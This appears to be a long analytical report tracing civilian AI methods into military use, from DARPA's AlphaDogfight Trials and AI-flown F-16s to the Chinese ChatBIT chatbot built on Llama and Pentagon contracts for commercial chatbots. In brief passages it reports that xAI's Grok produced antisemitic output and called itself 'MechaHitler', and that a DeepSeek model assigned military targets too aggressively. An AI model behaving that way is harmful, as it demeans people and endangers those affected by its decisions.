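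Rare rewards make this difficult. If an agent earns points only by hitting its opponent, an untrained agent may never earn any and so learn nothing. Engineers can add small rewards for progress, such as pointing the nose towards the opponent, or they can start with easy opponents and gradually move to harder ones. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) points out that extra rewards can encourage unintended behaviour and that they limit the agent's chances of finding a better tactic than its designers had in mind.

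In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponent is always about equally strong. But with simple self-play, the agent can cycle through the same strategies forever without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that has just learned to beat "rock" with "paper" will next learn to beat "paper" with "scissors", and can then return to "rock".

### Soft actor-critic: a reward for keeping options open

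An agent that settles too early on the first tactic that works may never discover a better one. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, addressed this by training the agent to earn as much reward as possible while acting as randomly as possible. The "actor" is the policy, and the "critic" is a second network that estimates how much reward will follow. The method looks for the policy π with the highest value of

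J(π) = Σₜ E[ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(· | sₜ)) ]

Here r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action a in state s at time t, and E is the average over everything that might happen under the policy. H is the entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its choices over many actions and zero when it always picks the same one. The number α sets how much the entropy bonus counts.

Suppose that two turns would earn 10 and 9.8 points. A policy that always picks the better one scores 10 and gets no bonus. A policy that chooses by coin toss averages 9.9 points plus a bonus of α × 0.69, where 0.69 is the entropy of a coin toss. With α = 1 it scores 10.59, more than the first policy. With α = 0.1 it scores 9.97, slightly less. The agent therefore keeps trying alternatives that are nearly as good, but drops clearly bad ones.

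Soft actor-critic can also learn repeatedly from stored experience, whereas many other algorithms need new data for every update. On the hardest tests, which included making a simulated humanoid walk, it learned considerably faster than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method OpenAI published in 2017. Haarnoja and colleagues acknowledge funding from the engineering company Siemens and Berkeley DeepDrive, a university research centre for automated driving. They list no military funder, so soft actor-critic is a clearer case of a civilian advance than the YOLO object detector, which the US Navy helped fund.

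### AlphaStar's league of opponents

DeepMind developed AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a game in which players build an economy and an army in real time and can't see most of what their opponents are doing. A preliminary version played two top professionals in January 2019, before DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019). *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that the finished program ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players, and describes the learning methods as "in principle applicable to other complex domains".

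KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) explains how AlphaStar used a league of agents to address the rock-paper-scissors problem. All the agents began by imitating human games. As they trained, the software regularly saved frozen copies of them, which stayed in the league as opponents. The main agents played against themselves and every frozen copy, so they lost games if they forgot how to beat an old strategy. Among the other agents, called exploiters, some played only against the main agents to expose their weaknesses, and others looked for strategies that would beat the league as a whole.

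DeepMind's staff built AlphaStar, so Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, presumably paid for it. AlphaStar's league is an idea rather than software, so anyone who read about it could build another.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In 2019 the Pentagon's DARPA chose eight teams to train agents for simulated dogfights (close-range battles between fighter aircraft). The contest was a precursor to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme to automate air combat and win pilots' trust in the automation. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the entrants ranged from major defence contractors to a firm of four people. Despite years of public warnings about military AI, DARPA ran the contest openly and streamed the final on YouTube.

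The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the arena largely from free software. JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator, calculated how each F-16 would move, and the agents connected to it through an interface modelled on OpenAI's Gym, a standard toolkit for reinforcement learning research. DeMay and colleagues, who organised the trials, credit open-source software with helping them meet a tight schedule. This second-rung evidence is as solid as any about the agents themselves.

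The rules made dogfighting much more like a game. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes them from the point of view of Lockheed Martin, the defence contractor that came second. There were no missiles. An aircraft damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a narrow cone in front of its own nose, 500 to 3,000 feet away, and did more damage at closer range. A pilot or agent that flew below 1,000 feet lost, and a fight that lasted five minutes was a draw. The simulator also gave each agent the exact position, speed, orientation and remaining "health" of the other aircraft, without the errors of a real sensor.

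The winner was Heron Systems, a company with about 30 employees. According to The Decoder's *Dogfight AI destroys Air Force pilots in VR test flight*, Heron trained more than 100 agents with different goals, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft, and made them compete in a league. Brett Darcey, Heron's vice president, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that the league was "pretty similar to what they used for AlphaStar".

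Darcey also said that Heron started with soft actor-critic, stopped making progress, and switched to PPO in about February or March 2020. The winning agent therefore used OpenAI's method rather than Berkeley's, although Berkeley's had done better in Haarnoja and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that learning from old experience matters most when new experience is hard to collect, and Heron could simulate years of flying on its own servers.

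Darcey explained that Heron trained for four billion time steps, though these are sometimes described as four billion simulated dogfights. He remembered each step as a tenth of a second long, which would make almost 13 years of flying. But he put the total at 31 years, which would take nearly ten billion such steps, so either one of his figures is wrong or they cover different amounts of training.

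In the final rounds, Heron beat Aurora Flight Sciences by 17 kills to 2 and Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4. It then faced an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's course for weapons instructors, and won all five fights. The agent usually won within seconds by shooting as the two aircraft flew straight at each other. Nobody had programmed this tactic. Darcey thinks it emerged because agents in the league had become so good at conventional manoeuvres that their fights ended in draws, and the agents that took head-on shots began to win.

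### What five wins to nil proved

At this particular game, the best agents were better than an expert pilot. Luck is unlikely to explain the score, because if the two sides had been equally good, the agent would have won all five fights only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the weapons course 5–0, according to Pope and colleagues.

But the game favored the agents, because the pilot had to judge the opponent's movements through a low-resolution virtual reality headset while the agent received exact numbers. Aviation Today (2020) reported that an Air Force weapons-school graduate called Heron's aim "superhuman" but warned that the contest was very different from real F-16 training. Darcey accepted the objection that the agent had perfect information, but said the contest was meant to show that people should take the technology seriously.

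Another approach had beaten such a pilot before reinforcement learning did. Pope and colleagues cite a 2016 program that defeated a weapons-school graduate in one of the Air Force's own simulators using "genetic fuzzy trees", a method that evolves sets of decision rules. AlphaDogfight was more surprising for how quickly the teams developed their programs. Most had less than a year, and the winner was a small company that was not among the Pentagon's traditional suppliers.

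### The published techniques in Lockheed Martin's agent

Heron's methods are known mainly from interviews, but Lockheed Martin's team wrote a full technical paper. Their agent, PHANG-MAN, consisted of three separately trained policies and a fourth that chose among them ten times a second. One tried to stay behind the opponent, out of its line of fire, and the other two attacked from any direction, one more cautiously than the other. The team trained all four with the soft actor-critic algorithm.

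The team combined this with several other published techniques. "Prioritised experience replay" stores past moments of flight and most often replays those the agent can learn most from. "Multi-step returns" credit an action with the rewards of the next several steps instead of only the next one. The training software followed Ape-X, a published design in which many simulators run at once and feed a single learner. The agent faced easy opponents first and harder ones later, including earlier versions of itself. It trained more often against those that still beat it. The programmers used PyTorch, a free machine learning library from Facebook, on computers rented from Amazon.

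Published methods were not enough on their own, so the military supplied the expertise in air combat, much as Project Maven had to supply its own labelled drone video. Former and serving military officers watched the agents fly, and the engineers changed the rewards until the behaviour looked right. Each of the three basic policies took up to a month to train.

Soft actor-critic and AlphaStar's league both reached military research use, the second rung of the evidence ladder. Pope and colleagues' paper is strong evidence for soft actor-critic. Heron was already using that method around the first trial in autumn 2019, so the lag was under two years. The evidence for AlphaStar's league is weaker because it rests on Heron's descriptions in interviews. Its lag was at most ten months from DeepMind's October 2019 announcement.

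Neither soft actor-critic nor AlphaStar's league seems to have been indispensable. Heron won after giving up soft actor-critic. The Johns Hopkins laboratory began building its own system for self-play against past versions of an agent in 2018, before DeepMind had shown AlphaStar in public, so someone would probably have used some form of league in the trials anyway. AlphaStar did show that the approach worked on a very hard game, which may have persuaded a small company to take the risk of using it.

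### From the simulator to real aircraft

The X-62A is a one-of-a-kind F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reported that an AI agent had flown it for more than 17 hours. Later that year, the X-62A flew in the first dogfights between an AI-controlled fighter and one with a human pilot, but the Air Force did not publish a score. Lockheed Martin (2024) reported that engineers changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights.

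Some of the companies from the simulated contest took part. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* lists Lockheed Martin, EpiSci and Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems in 2021. So Heron's experience was probably used on the aircraft, but no published account shows that its league or its trained agent was.

The table lists the main flights. "Likely" means the developers do not name their method, but either they describe something that resembles reinforcement learning or their project grew out of one that used it.

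| Flights | What the agent did | What people did | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A dogfights, 2023–24 | Flew against a crewed F-16 at close range | Safety pilots on board | Likely |
| X-62A, "Have Remy", autumn 2025 | Tried to evade simulated missiles | Took off, started each run, took back control and landed | Likely |
| X-62A, "Have Heat", April 2026 | Flew into position to intercept a real aircraft | Crew on board, and another pilot flying the target | Likely |
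| VENOM F-16, mid-2026 | Controlled the flight | Pilot monitored and could switch the agent off | Likely |
| Gripen E with Helsing's agent, from May 2025 | Flew mock combat beyond visual range | Pilot on board | Likely |
| Gripen E with Saab's own agents, about 2024–26 | Practised area denial, damage assessment and other tasks | Pilot on board | Part of Saab's training programme |

The Have Remy flights tested whether agents would fly a real jet as they had flown the simulated one. The crew chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet and pressed "go". Aerospace America reports that the agents mostly flew as expected, but to turn left, one banked right and pushed the nose down, so the crew floated out of their seats. The missiles existed only in software, and some were impossible to evade. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) mentions billions of simulated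 missions, which is the main reason to think that the agents learned by trial and error.

During Have Heat, an agent on the X-62A used an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38, a training jet, 27 times in eight flights. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) stresses that earlier tests had relied on simulated target data. The company announced the result in August but did not give the number of failed attempts, so the success rate can't be calculated. One of its executives called the X-62A "an operational combat aircraft", but it is a research plane.

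The VENOM tests matter because they use F-16s from the ordinary fleet. DARPA (2026) says engineers automated the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot can move between human and AI control with one switch. The jets are still testbeds, and DARPA will use them in its next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements. The name refers to military reinforcements, so it isn't evidence that the programme uses reinforcement learning.

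Saab, the Swedish maker of the Gripen, is the closest to operational use. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) reports that the company has tested its own agents in the air for about two years and considers them ready to deploy. Peter Nilsson, its head of advanced programmes, said the only delay was the time the Swedish customer would need to absorb them, which could be "months, or single digits of years". A different agent, Centaur, from the German defence company Helsing, flew the long-range mock battles that helped make the Gripen tests known.

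Nilsson's estimate comes from a company with a product to sell, and the range he gave is wide. AIN also reports that Saab's new computing centre can run a one-hour test flight a billion times in the time its older machines needed for 1,200 runs. That is over 800,000 times as many, far more than new chips alone would explain, so the comparison may be between one small computer and the whole centre. None of the flights in the table was an operational mission, so they are evidence of military research use, however realistic the aircraft.

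### What did not carry over from games

A game-playing agent trains in the same program it will later compete in, but a flight simulator only approximates an aircraft. Pope and colleagues found that even a small mismatch could turn a win into a loss. When they moved PHANG-MAN to a different type of graphics chip, its calculations changed by about one part in a million. At 50 decisions a second, these differences built up until the aircraft followed a different path. The team solved the problem by cutting the numbers off after a few decimal places, but no such fix exists for the effects of wind or a worn engine.

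The Have Remy engineers took the opposite approach and varied the simulator at random during training. The idea is that an agent that can fly many slightly inaccurate versions of an F-16 will also be able to fly the real one. The participants who spoke to Aerospace America all said this had worked, though they were judging their own project and had made only about six flights.

The AlphaDogfight agents had perfect information, so in this respect their task was easier than that of AlphaStar, which inspired some of them and had to play StarCraft with most of the map hidden. Have Heat was somewhat more realistic because it replaced the exact coordinates with a real sensor, but it involved only one target. James Valpiani, the general who ran DARPA's follow-on programme until July 2026, said that "many hard questions remain" about how far anyone can trust such agents in the confusion of combat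 beyond visual range.

Losing a game also does no damage, so Heron's agents could crash as often as they needed to. For its first real flights, the company planned to use small, cheap drones "because we are going to crash them". Aircraft with people on board need other safeguards. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a second set of tests in April 2026, called Have Holidays, which included stricter rules to stop an agent from exceeding limits set by the user.

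Finally, an agent that wins one-on-one fights isn't necessarily a good wingman. Darcey said that Heron's agent could not take instructions. In a two-against-two fight, it might use tactics that relied on its human partner also flying head-on at the enemy, and it would be in trouble when the partner refused to take that risk. He compared this to people who had played the video game Dota 2 alongside OpenAI's program and felt that they were solving a puzzle, because they had to work out what its strategy required of them. DARPA now hopes that one pilot will be able to command a team of uncrewed aircraft.

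## Meta's Llama and the Chinese military chatbot ChatBIT

Chinese researchers built ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence, from a language model that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had already trained. The companies in the AlphaDogfight Trials, by contrast, borrowed published methods but had to train their own agents. Two of the ChatBIT researchers worked for the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company was unlikely to notice a breach unless the researchers published their work, which they did in June 2024.

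### What Meta could see and stop

Llama is a family of large language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Meta released the first version in February 2023. Like OpenAI's Whisper, it was an open-weight model, so people could run it on their own computers, where Meta could neither see nor stop what they did. Meta tells developers in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it "cannot access, view, or use" the inputs or outputs of a downloaded Llama model unless they share them.

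Meta therefore had to rely on legal terms. The first version's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* allowed only non-commercial research and ruled out "military purposes" and surveillance. Any breach ended the licence automatically, but a copy on a computer in Beijing would still work. The next version's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* also banned military uses and espionage.

At first, Meta also decided case by case which researchers could have the weights. Unauthorised copies circulated anyway, according to Surf Wiki. It isn't publicly known how the ChatBIT team got its copy.

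### How the researchers made ChatBIT

Zhang, Li and colleagues wanted a chatbot for open-source intelligence, which is drawn from information that anyone can obtain, such as news reports. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (2024) describes existing language models as unsuitable because they invented too many facts. Three of the six authors were from the Beijing Institute of Technology and one was from Minzu University, both civilian universities, and Beijing's natural science foundation funded the work.

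The team collected about 100,000 dialogue records and used them to fine-tune a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. The abstract describes the records as material from the internet, but news reports called them "military dialogue records", which could suggest conversations between soldiers.

Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, cites the ChatBIT paper when describing a cheap kind of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, so the team probably used it. A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W alone and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

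W′ = W + BA

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. If B has 5,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 5,000 columns, together they contain only 80,000, about 0.3% as many as W. The training software adjusts those 80,000 numbers, and the model keeps most of what it learned from its original training.

Even without this shortcut, fine-tuning is cheap. The Vicuna Team (2023), a group from several universities, fine-tuned a Llama model of the same size into a general chatbot, Vicuna-13B, using 70,000 conversations. This took eight graphics processors one day and cost around $300. Meta's original training took 135,000 processor-hours, about 700 times as many as the fine-tuning.

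These figures weaken an objection that Joelle Pineau, a vice president at Meta, raised in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, the Reuters story by Pomfret and Pang that made ChatBIT widely known. She called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) used to train most language models. But the ChatBIT team didn't need trillions of tokens, because Meta had already done that part of the training.

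Accounts differ on which Llama the team used. Pomfret and Pang wrote that it was Llama 2, released in February 2023, but that is the release date of the first Llama. Cheung also names Llama 2 but cites Meta's paper on the first version. The abstract and The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* both use the name "LLaMA-13B", so the base model was almost certainly the first Llama, which makes the lag about 16 months. Both versions' terms banned military use, so the choice of version doesn't affect whether the team broke them.

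According to Pomfret and Pang, the researchers designed ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and to provide reliable information for operational decisions. They hoped to explore its use in strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions later. They did not specify whether the chatbot was in service. Cheung reports that, in the developers' own opinion, it was ready to answer military questions and support operations. The paper is strong evidence of military research use, the second rung of the evidence ladder, but it is no evidence of operational use.

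### Where the 90% figure came from

Pomfret and Pang reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT only with Vicuna-13B, not with GPT-4. The 90% figure comes from Vicuna's own launch announcement, more than a year earlier.

The Vicuna team had asked several chatbots 80 questions, including role-playing scenarios, estimation puzzles and coding tasks. GPT-4 was the judge. It saw two chatbots' answers side by side and gave each a mark out of ten. These are the total marks:

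| Vicuna's opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

Vicuna's 638 marks were 92% of ChatGPT's 693, so the figure compares Vicuna with the ChatGPT of March 2023, not with GPT-4. Vicuna's total ranged from 638 to 704 depending on its opponent, presumably for the same 80 answers, so a difference of a few percentage points means little. By the same kind of calculation, the original Llama model, which had not been trained to hold a conversation, got 74% of Vicuna's marks. The Vicuna team called the test "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics.

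Zhang and colleagues used different measures, BLEU and ROUGE, which count how much of a chatbot's wording matches a reference answer. In its simplest form,

ROUGE-1 = words shared with the reference answer / words in the reference answer

BLEU and ROUGE score an answer by how closely its wording matches a reference answer, which makes them poor measures for a project meant to stop a chatbot from inventing facts. If the reference answer is "The laboratory is in Maryland", the wrong answer "The laboratory is in Ohio" contains 80% of its words, while the correct answer "Maryland" contains only 20%. ChatBIT's lead was also small, at 2.4 points on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points on three versions of ROUGE. Some of this lead may simply reflect training on military text, since models pick up the usual phrasing of their subject and Vicuna was trained on general conversations.

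In one of the paper's examples, ChatBIT gave a full and accurate answer about the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna gave a wrong one, according to Cheung. The researchers chose the examples, which don't show how often ChatBIT made mistakes. The results suggest only that a specialised chatbot did somewhat better on military questions than a general one of the same size.

### Meta's reply and its exception for allies

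Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Fortune (2024) reported that Meta also dismissed the model as "outdated" and its role as "irrelevant". The first Llama was old by the field's standards, and Meta had released Llama 3.2 by November 2024. But the older model's age was little reassurance, because Meta's newer models were just as easy to download.

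Reuters published its story on November 1, 2024. Within four days, Meta's president of global affairs announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that US defence and national security agencies could use Llama, along with contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents. Scale AI was fine-tuning it for tasks at least as military as any the ChatBIT team had described, including planning operations and "identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

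NDTV's *Meta Opens Its AI Models To US Defence Agencies And Contractors* describes the change as an exception to Meta's use policy. Meta also extended the exception to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* still prohibits military use, but whether such work is allowed now depends on who is doing it, and government agencies can ask Meta for permission case by case.

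Meta probably decided to make the exception before the ChatBIT story came out, although the timing made it look like a response. Clegg described several of the contractors' projects as already under way. The story may at most have affected when Meta announced the exception.

### From Llama to DeepSeek

Other Chinese military work also involved Llama. Cheung describes a simulation in which researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to help plan radar jamming. They reported reward scores 25–31% higher, on a scale they had set themselves. In *Artificial Eyes*, Haver (2025) identifies an October 2024 patent application in which China's National University of Defense Technology proposed using Llama 2 to help process satellite images.

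The PLA then turned its attention to Chinese models. The company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025, and PLA and defence industry purchasing documents began to mention DeepSeek the next month. By late May, Haver had counted more than 150 references to the company in these documents, though some of them appeared more than once. Other Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, came up much less often.

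Later counts are smaller but show the same preference. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identified dozens of separate documents from a six-month period that asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. According to The Jerusalem Post, Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen. The counts used different samples and counting rules, so they don't show a rise or fall. They are also small compared with the roughly 25,000 notices that the PLA's purchasing platform posts every day.

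McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026) draws on thousands of AI-related PLA documents. One unit requested DeepSeek for translation, document writing and the analysis of flight paths. Others wanted it for propaganda, a cyber training range and a system to command groups of uncrewed vehicles. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which US export rules restrict, to do modelling work with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B.

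A unit may not have received what it requested, and McFaul and Bresnick accept that the documents can't support broad claims about how far the PLA has adopted AI. But there is evidence of purchases. Cheung and Lau found that private companies had won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools, which puts DeepSeek on the third rung. The supplier TRS claims to have sold an intelligence model to several defence departments, and Haver thinks it likely that the PLA uses DeepSeek for intelligence.

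FDD's *China’s Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) cites a South China Morning Post story that the PLA had begun using DeepSeek's models in non-combat roles. If the newspaper was right, DeepSeek reached the highest rung, documented operational use, within about two months of R1's release. There is no comparable evidence that the PLA has used the models in combat.

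Some Chinese military experts have doubts about the models. According to Cheung and Lau, researchers at an army academy judged R1 too large for small autonomous platforms and found that another DeepSeek model, V3, sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Other evaluators noted that results were unreliable on poor networks and that tests were too small to support firm conclusions.

### Did Llama's release help China's military?

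Cheung argues that Llama is already improving China's defence capabilities and that Meta's licence terms are "paper tigers". Cheung is clearly right about the licence, but the evidence for better defence capabilities is much thinner, since it consists mostly of papers and simulations by people with a reason to report success. CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024) reports that Michael McCaul, then chairman of the US House Foreign Affairs Committee, used the ChatBIT story to call for a bill that could have restricted American open-weight models.

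Clegg had already given Meta's answer in March 2024, before the ChatBIT paper came out. If American companies held back their models, he said in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says Limits on Sharing AI Technology May Dim US Influence* (2024), others would take their place. Meta had an obvious interest in this argument, but later events largely support it. The best evidence predates DeepSeek's rise. In November 2023, nine months after Llama's release and seven months before the ChatBIT paper, DataExa, a Chinese company that supplies the PLA, released a video of its "Tianji" military model. According to Haver, the video indicates that Tianji's intelligence chatbot ran on ChatGLM, an open model from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, although DataExa could have used Llama, which its development platform also included.

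So Llama was convenient but not essential for a chatbot like ChatBIT. Without it, the team might have started some months later or used a weaker model. Keeping weights private wouldn't have shut out the PLA completely. Haver found a June 2024 patent application from another institute of the Academy of Military Science that discusses fine-tuning through OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model. OpenAI could at least close an account if it found out who was behind it.

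It is unclear whether the Chinese substitutes for Llama would have been as good without it. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, notes that Chinese companies built their competing systems partly with Western open-source tools. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a 70-billion-parameter model that it had made by fine-tuning one of Meta's Llama models on the output of its own R1 model. If that is the "DeepSeek-70B" the PLA laboratory wanted, the laboratory was asking for a modified version of Llama. Llama may therefore have helped China's military more through Chinese companies than through ChatBIT, but nobody has measured by how much.

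By 2026 Meta was presenting open release as a way to compete with China. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, to challenge the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot. Their models were already close to the best American ones, so Muse Spark's weights would probably add less to what the PLA could get at home than Llama's did in 2023.

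## Commercial language models inside the US military

The ChatBIT researchers needed only a copy of Llama, and Meta had no say in what they did with it. The language models that the US military uses most widely are hosted, so the military needs the supplier's cooperation. The main ones are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and all four companies had Pentagon contracts by July 2025. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude, and the Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude.

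### How a public chatbot reaches a classified network

The supplier first has to allow military work. Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The rewritten policy still told customers not to "develop or use weapons" but no longer mentioned the military, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). OpenAI said it wanted a clearer document, but its spokesperson also said the company hoped to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA.

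Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told The Intercept that the narrower ban could let OpenAI support military operations as long as it wasn't developing weapons, narrowly defined. She thought it would be disingenuous to separate weapons from the command systems that direct them. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, objected that the new policy put legality ahead of safety, since developing weapons is often lawful.

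Custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform suggested that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork while the company's old ban on military use was in place. In 2023, OpenAI declined to say whether it would enforce the ban. This puts the lag between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and its military use at under 14 months, though only for informal use by individuals.

Anthropic made narrower changes in June 2024, writing exceptions into its contracts with selected government agencies so they could use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as exposing sabotage campaigns or giving early warning of military action. It kept its bans on disinformation, malicious cyber operations, and designing or using weapons. On February 4, 2025, Google dropped its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance, as AFP reported in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for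 weapons or surveillance* (2025).

The model also has to run on servers that the government trusts with its data. The Pentagon grades cloud services by "Impact Level". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data, and Level 6 secret data. Top secret systems need a separate authorisation under the intelligence agencies' rules. The grades concern how securely a service stores and processes data, so they don't guarantee that a chatbot's answers are correct.

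OpenAI's models were approved through Microsoft, which sells them on its Azure cloud. They were cleared for Level 5 in September 2024, for top secret work in January 2025 and for Level 6 in February 2025, according to Phillips (2025) in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*. In November 2024, Palantir began offering Claude within its own AI platform, in a Level 6 environment supported by Amazon's cloud, according to the companies' announcement in TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024). A year earlier, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks had said that most such products weren't mature enough to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

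An approved model may still go unused. By April 2025 OpenAI's models were cleared for every classification level, and Microsoft named Palantir as an early adopter on its secret and top secret clouds. Yet Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said the department had depended on a single AI supplier, Anthropic. He couldn't simply switch on other models, he said, because classified systems "take a lot of work to integrate on". Contractors such as Palantir do much of this work, connecting the model to military data and to the programs analysts already use.

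Some suppliers also adapt their models. In June 2025 Anthropic released a version of Claude for agencies that work with classified information. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), it refuses less often when given classified material and is better at the languages and documents these agencies deal with. The lower refusal rate matters because intelligence analysts need a model that will discuss secret documents. OpenAI began offering custom national security models on a limited basis the same month.

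These are the earliest documented dates for each step, and some steps may have happened sooner:

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosened its usage rules | January 2024 | June 2024 | February 2025 | – |
| On a government cloud for unclassified work | September 2024 | June 2024 | December 2025 | August 2026 |
| Cleared or contracted for classified work | January 2025 | November 2024 | 2026 | 2026 |
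| Government or military version | By June 2025 | June 2025 | December 2025 | July 2025 |
| Pentagon contract | June 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025 |

### Four contracts, described in different ways

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. It wanted help with "agentic" AI, which carries out multi-step tasks rather than only answering questions. Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the department did not specify the missions. xAI launched a government product line the same day, shortly after an update caused its chatbot Grok to produce antisemitic comments and call itself "MechaHitler".

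OpenAI had already announced a contract of the same size in June, presumably the one that the Pentagon counted again in July. OpenAI (2025) described the work as improving administration, with examples such as health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence. The Pentagon's description included frontline warfighting as well as office functions, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). The descriptions don't strictly conflict, since OpenAI gave only examples, but the company's announcement didn't mention frontline warfighting.

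The contract was small relative to OpenAI's revenue. TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* puts the company's annualised revenue at $10 billion that June, so the contract was worth at most about one week's sales.

Anthropic agreed to spend two years building prototypes fine-tuned on Defense Department data. It said Claude was already part of "mission workflows on classified networks" through Palantir. This was the first clear public statement of its military use, 28 months after Claude's first release in March 2023.

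### Office work on GenAI.mil

Most military users use these models through GenAI.mil, a website that the Pentagon launched in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Gemini was the first model available. ChatGPT and Grok became available on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude, until its dispute with Anthropic.

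GenAI.mil is for unclassified work, up to Level 5. The Pentagon's announcement of its version of ChatGPT lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as uses, all of which involve a lot of documents. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave the example of filling out travel forms.

In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), two officials who spoke anonymously to DefenseScoop disagreed about how useful GenAI.mil is. One refuses to look at a subordinate's work unless they have run it through AI at least once. The other pays for Claude at home, reported getting as much done there in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems, and complained of being unable to build agents or connect the government's models to email. Some users apparently had tools that others lacked, since a Navy photograph in the same article shows GenAI.mil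 staff teaching sailors to build agents that July.

Michael said in 2026 that the number of people using AI in the department had risen from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in a year, according to ExecutiveGov. The 1.5 million would be about half of those eligible for GenAI.mil, but the figure isn't limited to that site. It also combines people who tried a chatbot once with daily users.

### Language models in the Maven Smart System

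The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, runs on classified networks. Its language models let analysts ask questions in ordinary English about intelligence reports and the objects that computer vision has found.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the tools, drawing partly on unpublished Palantir documents. The language model works through Palantir's AI platform, which gives it access to military data. One tool lets users ask questions about documents they have uploaded. Another provides assistants that draw on an organisation's information, and a third lets people without programming skills build functions that use a language model. Maven also has a searchable library of the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, which can otherwise be very slow.

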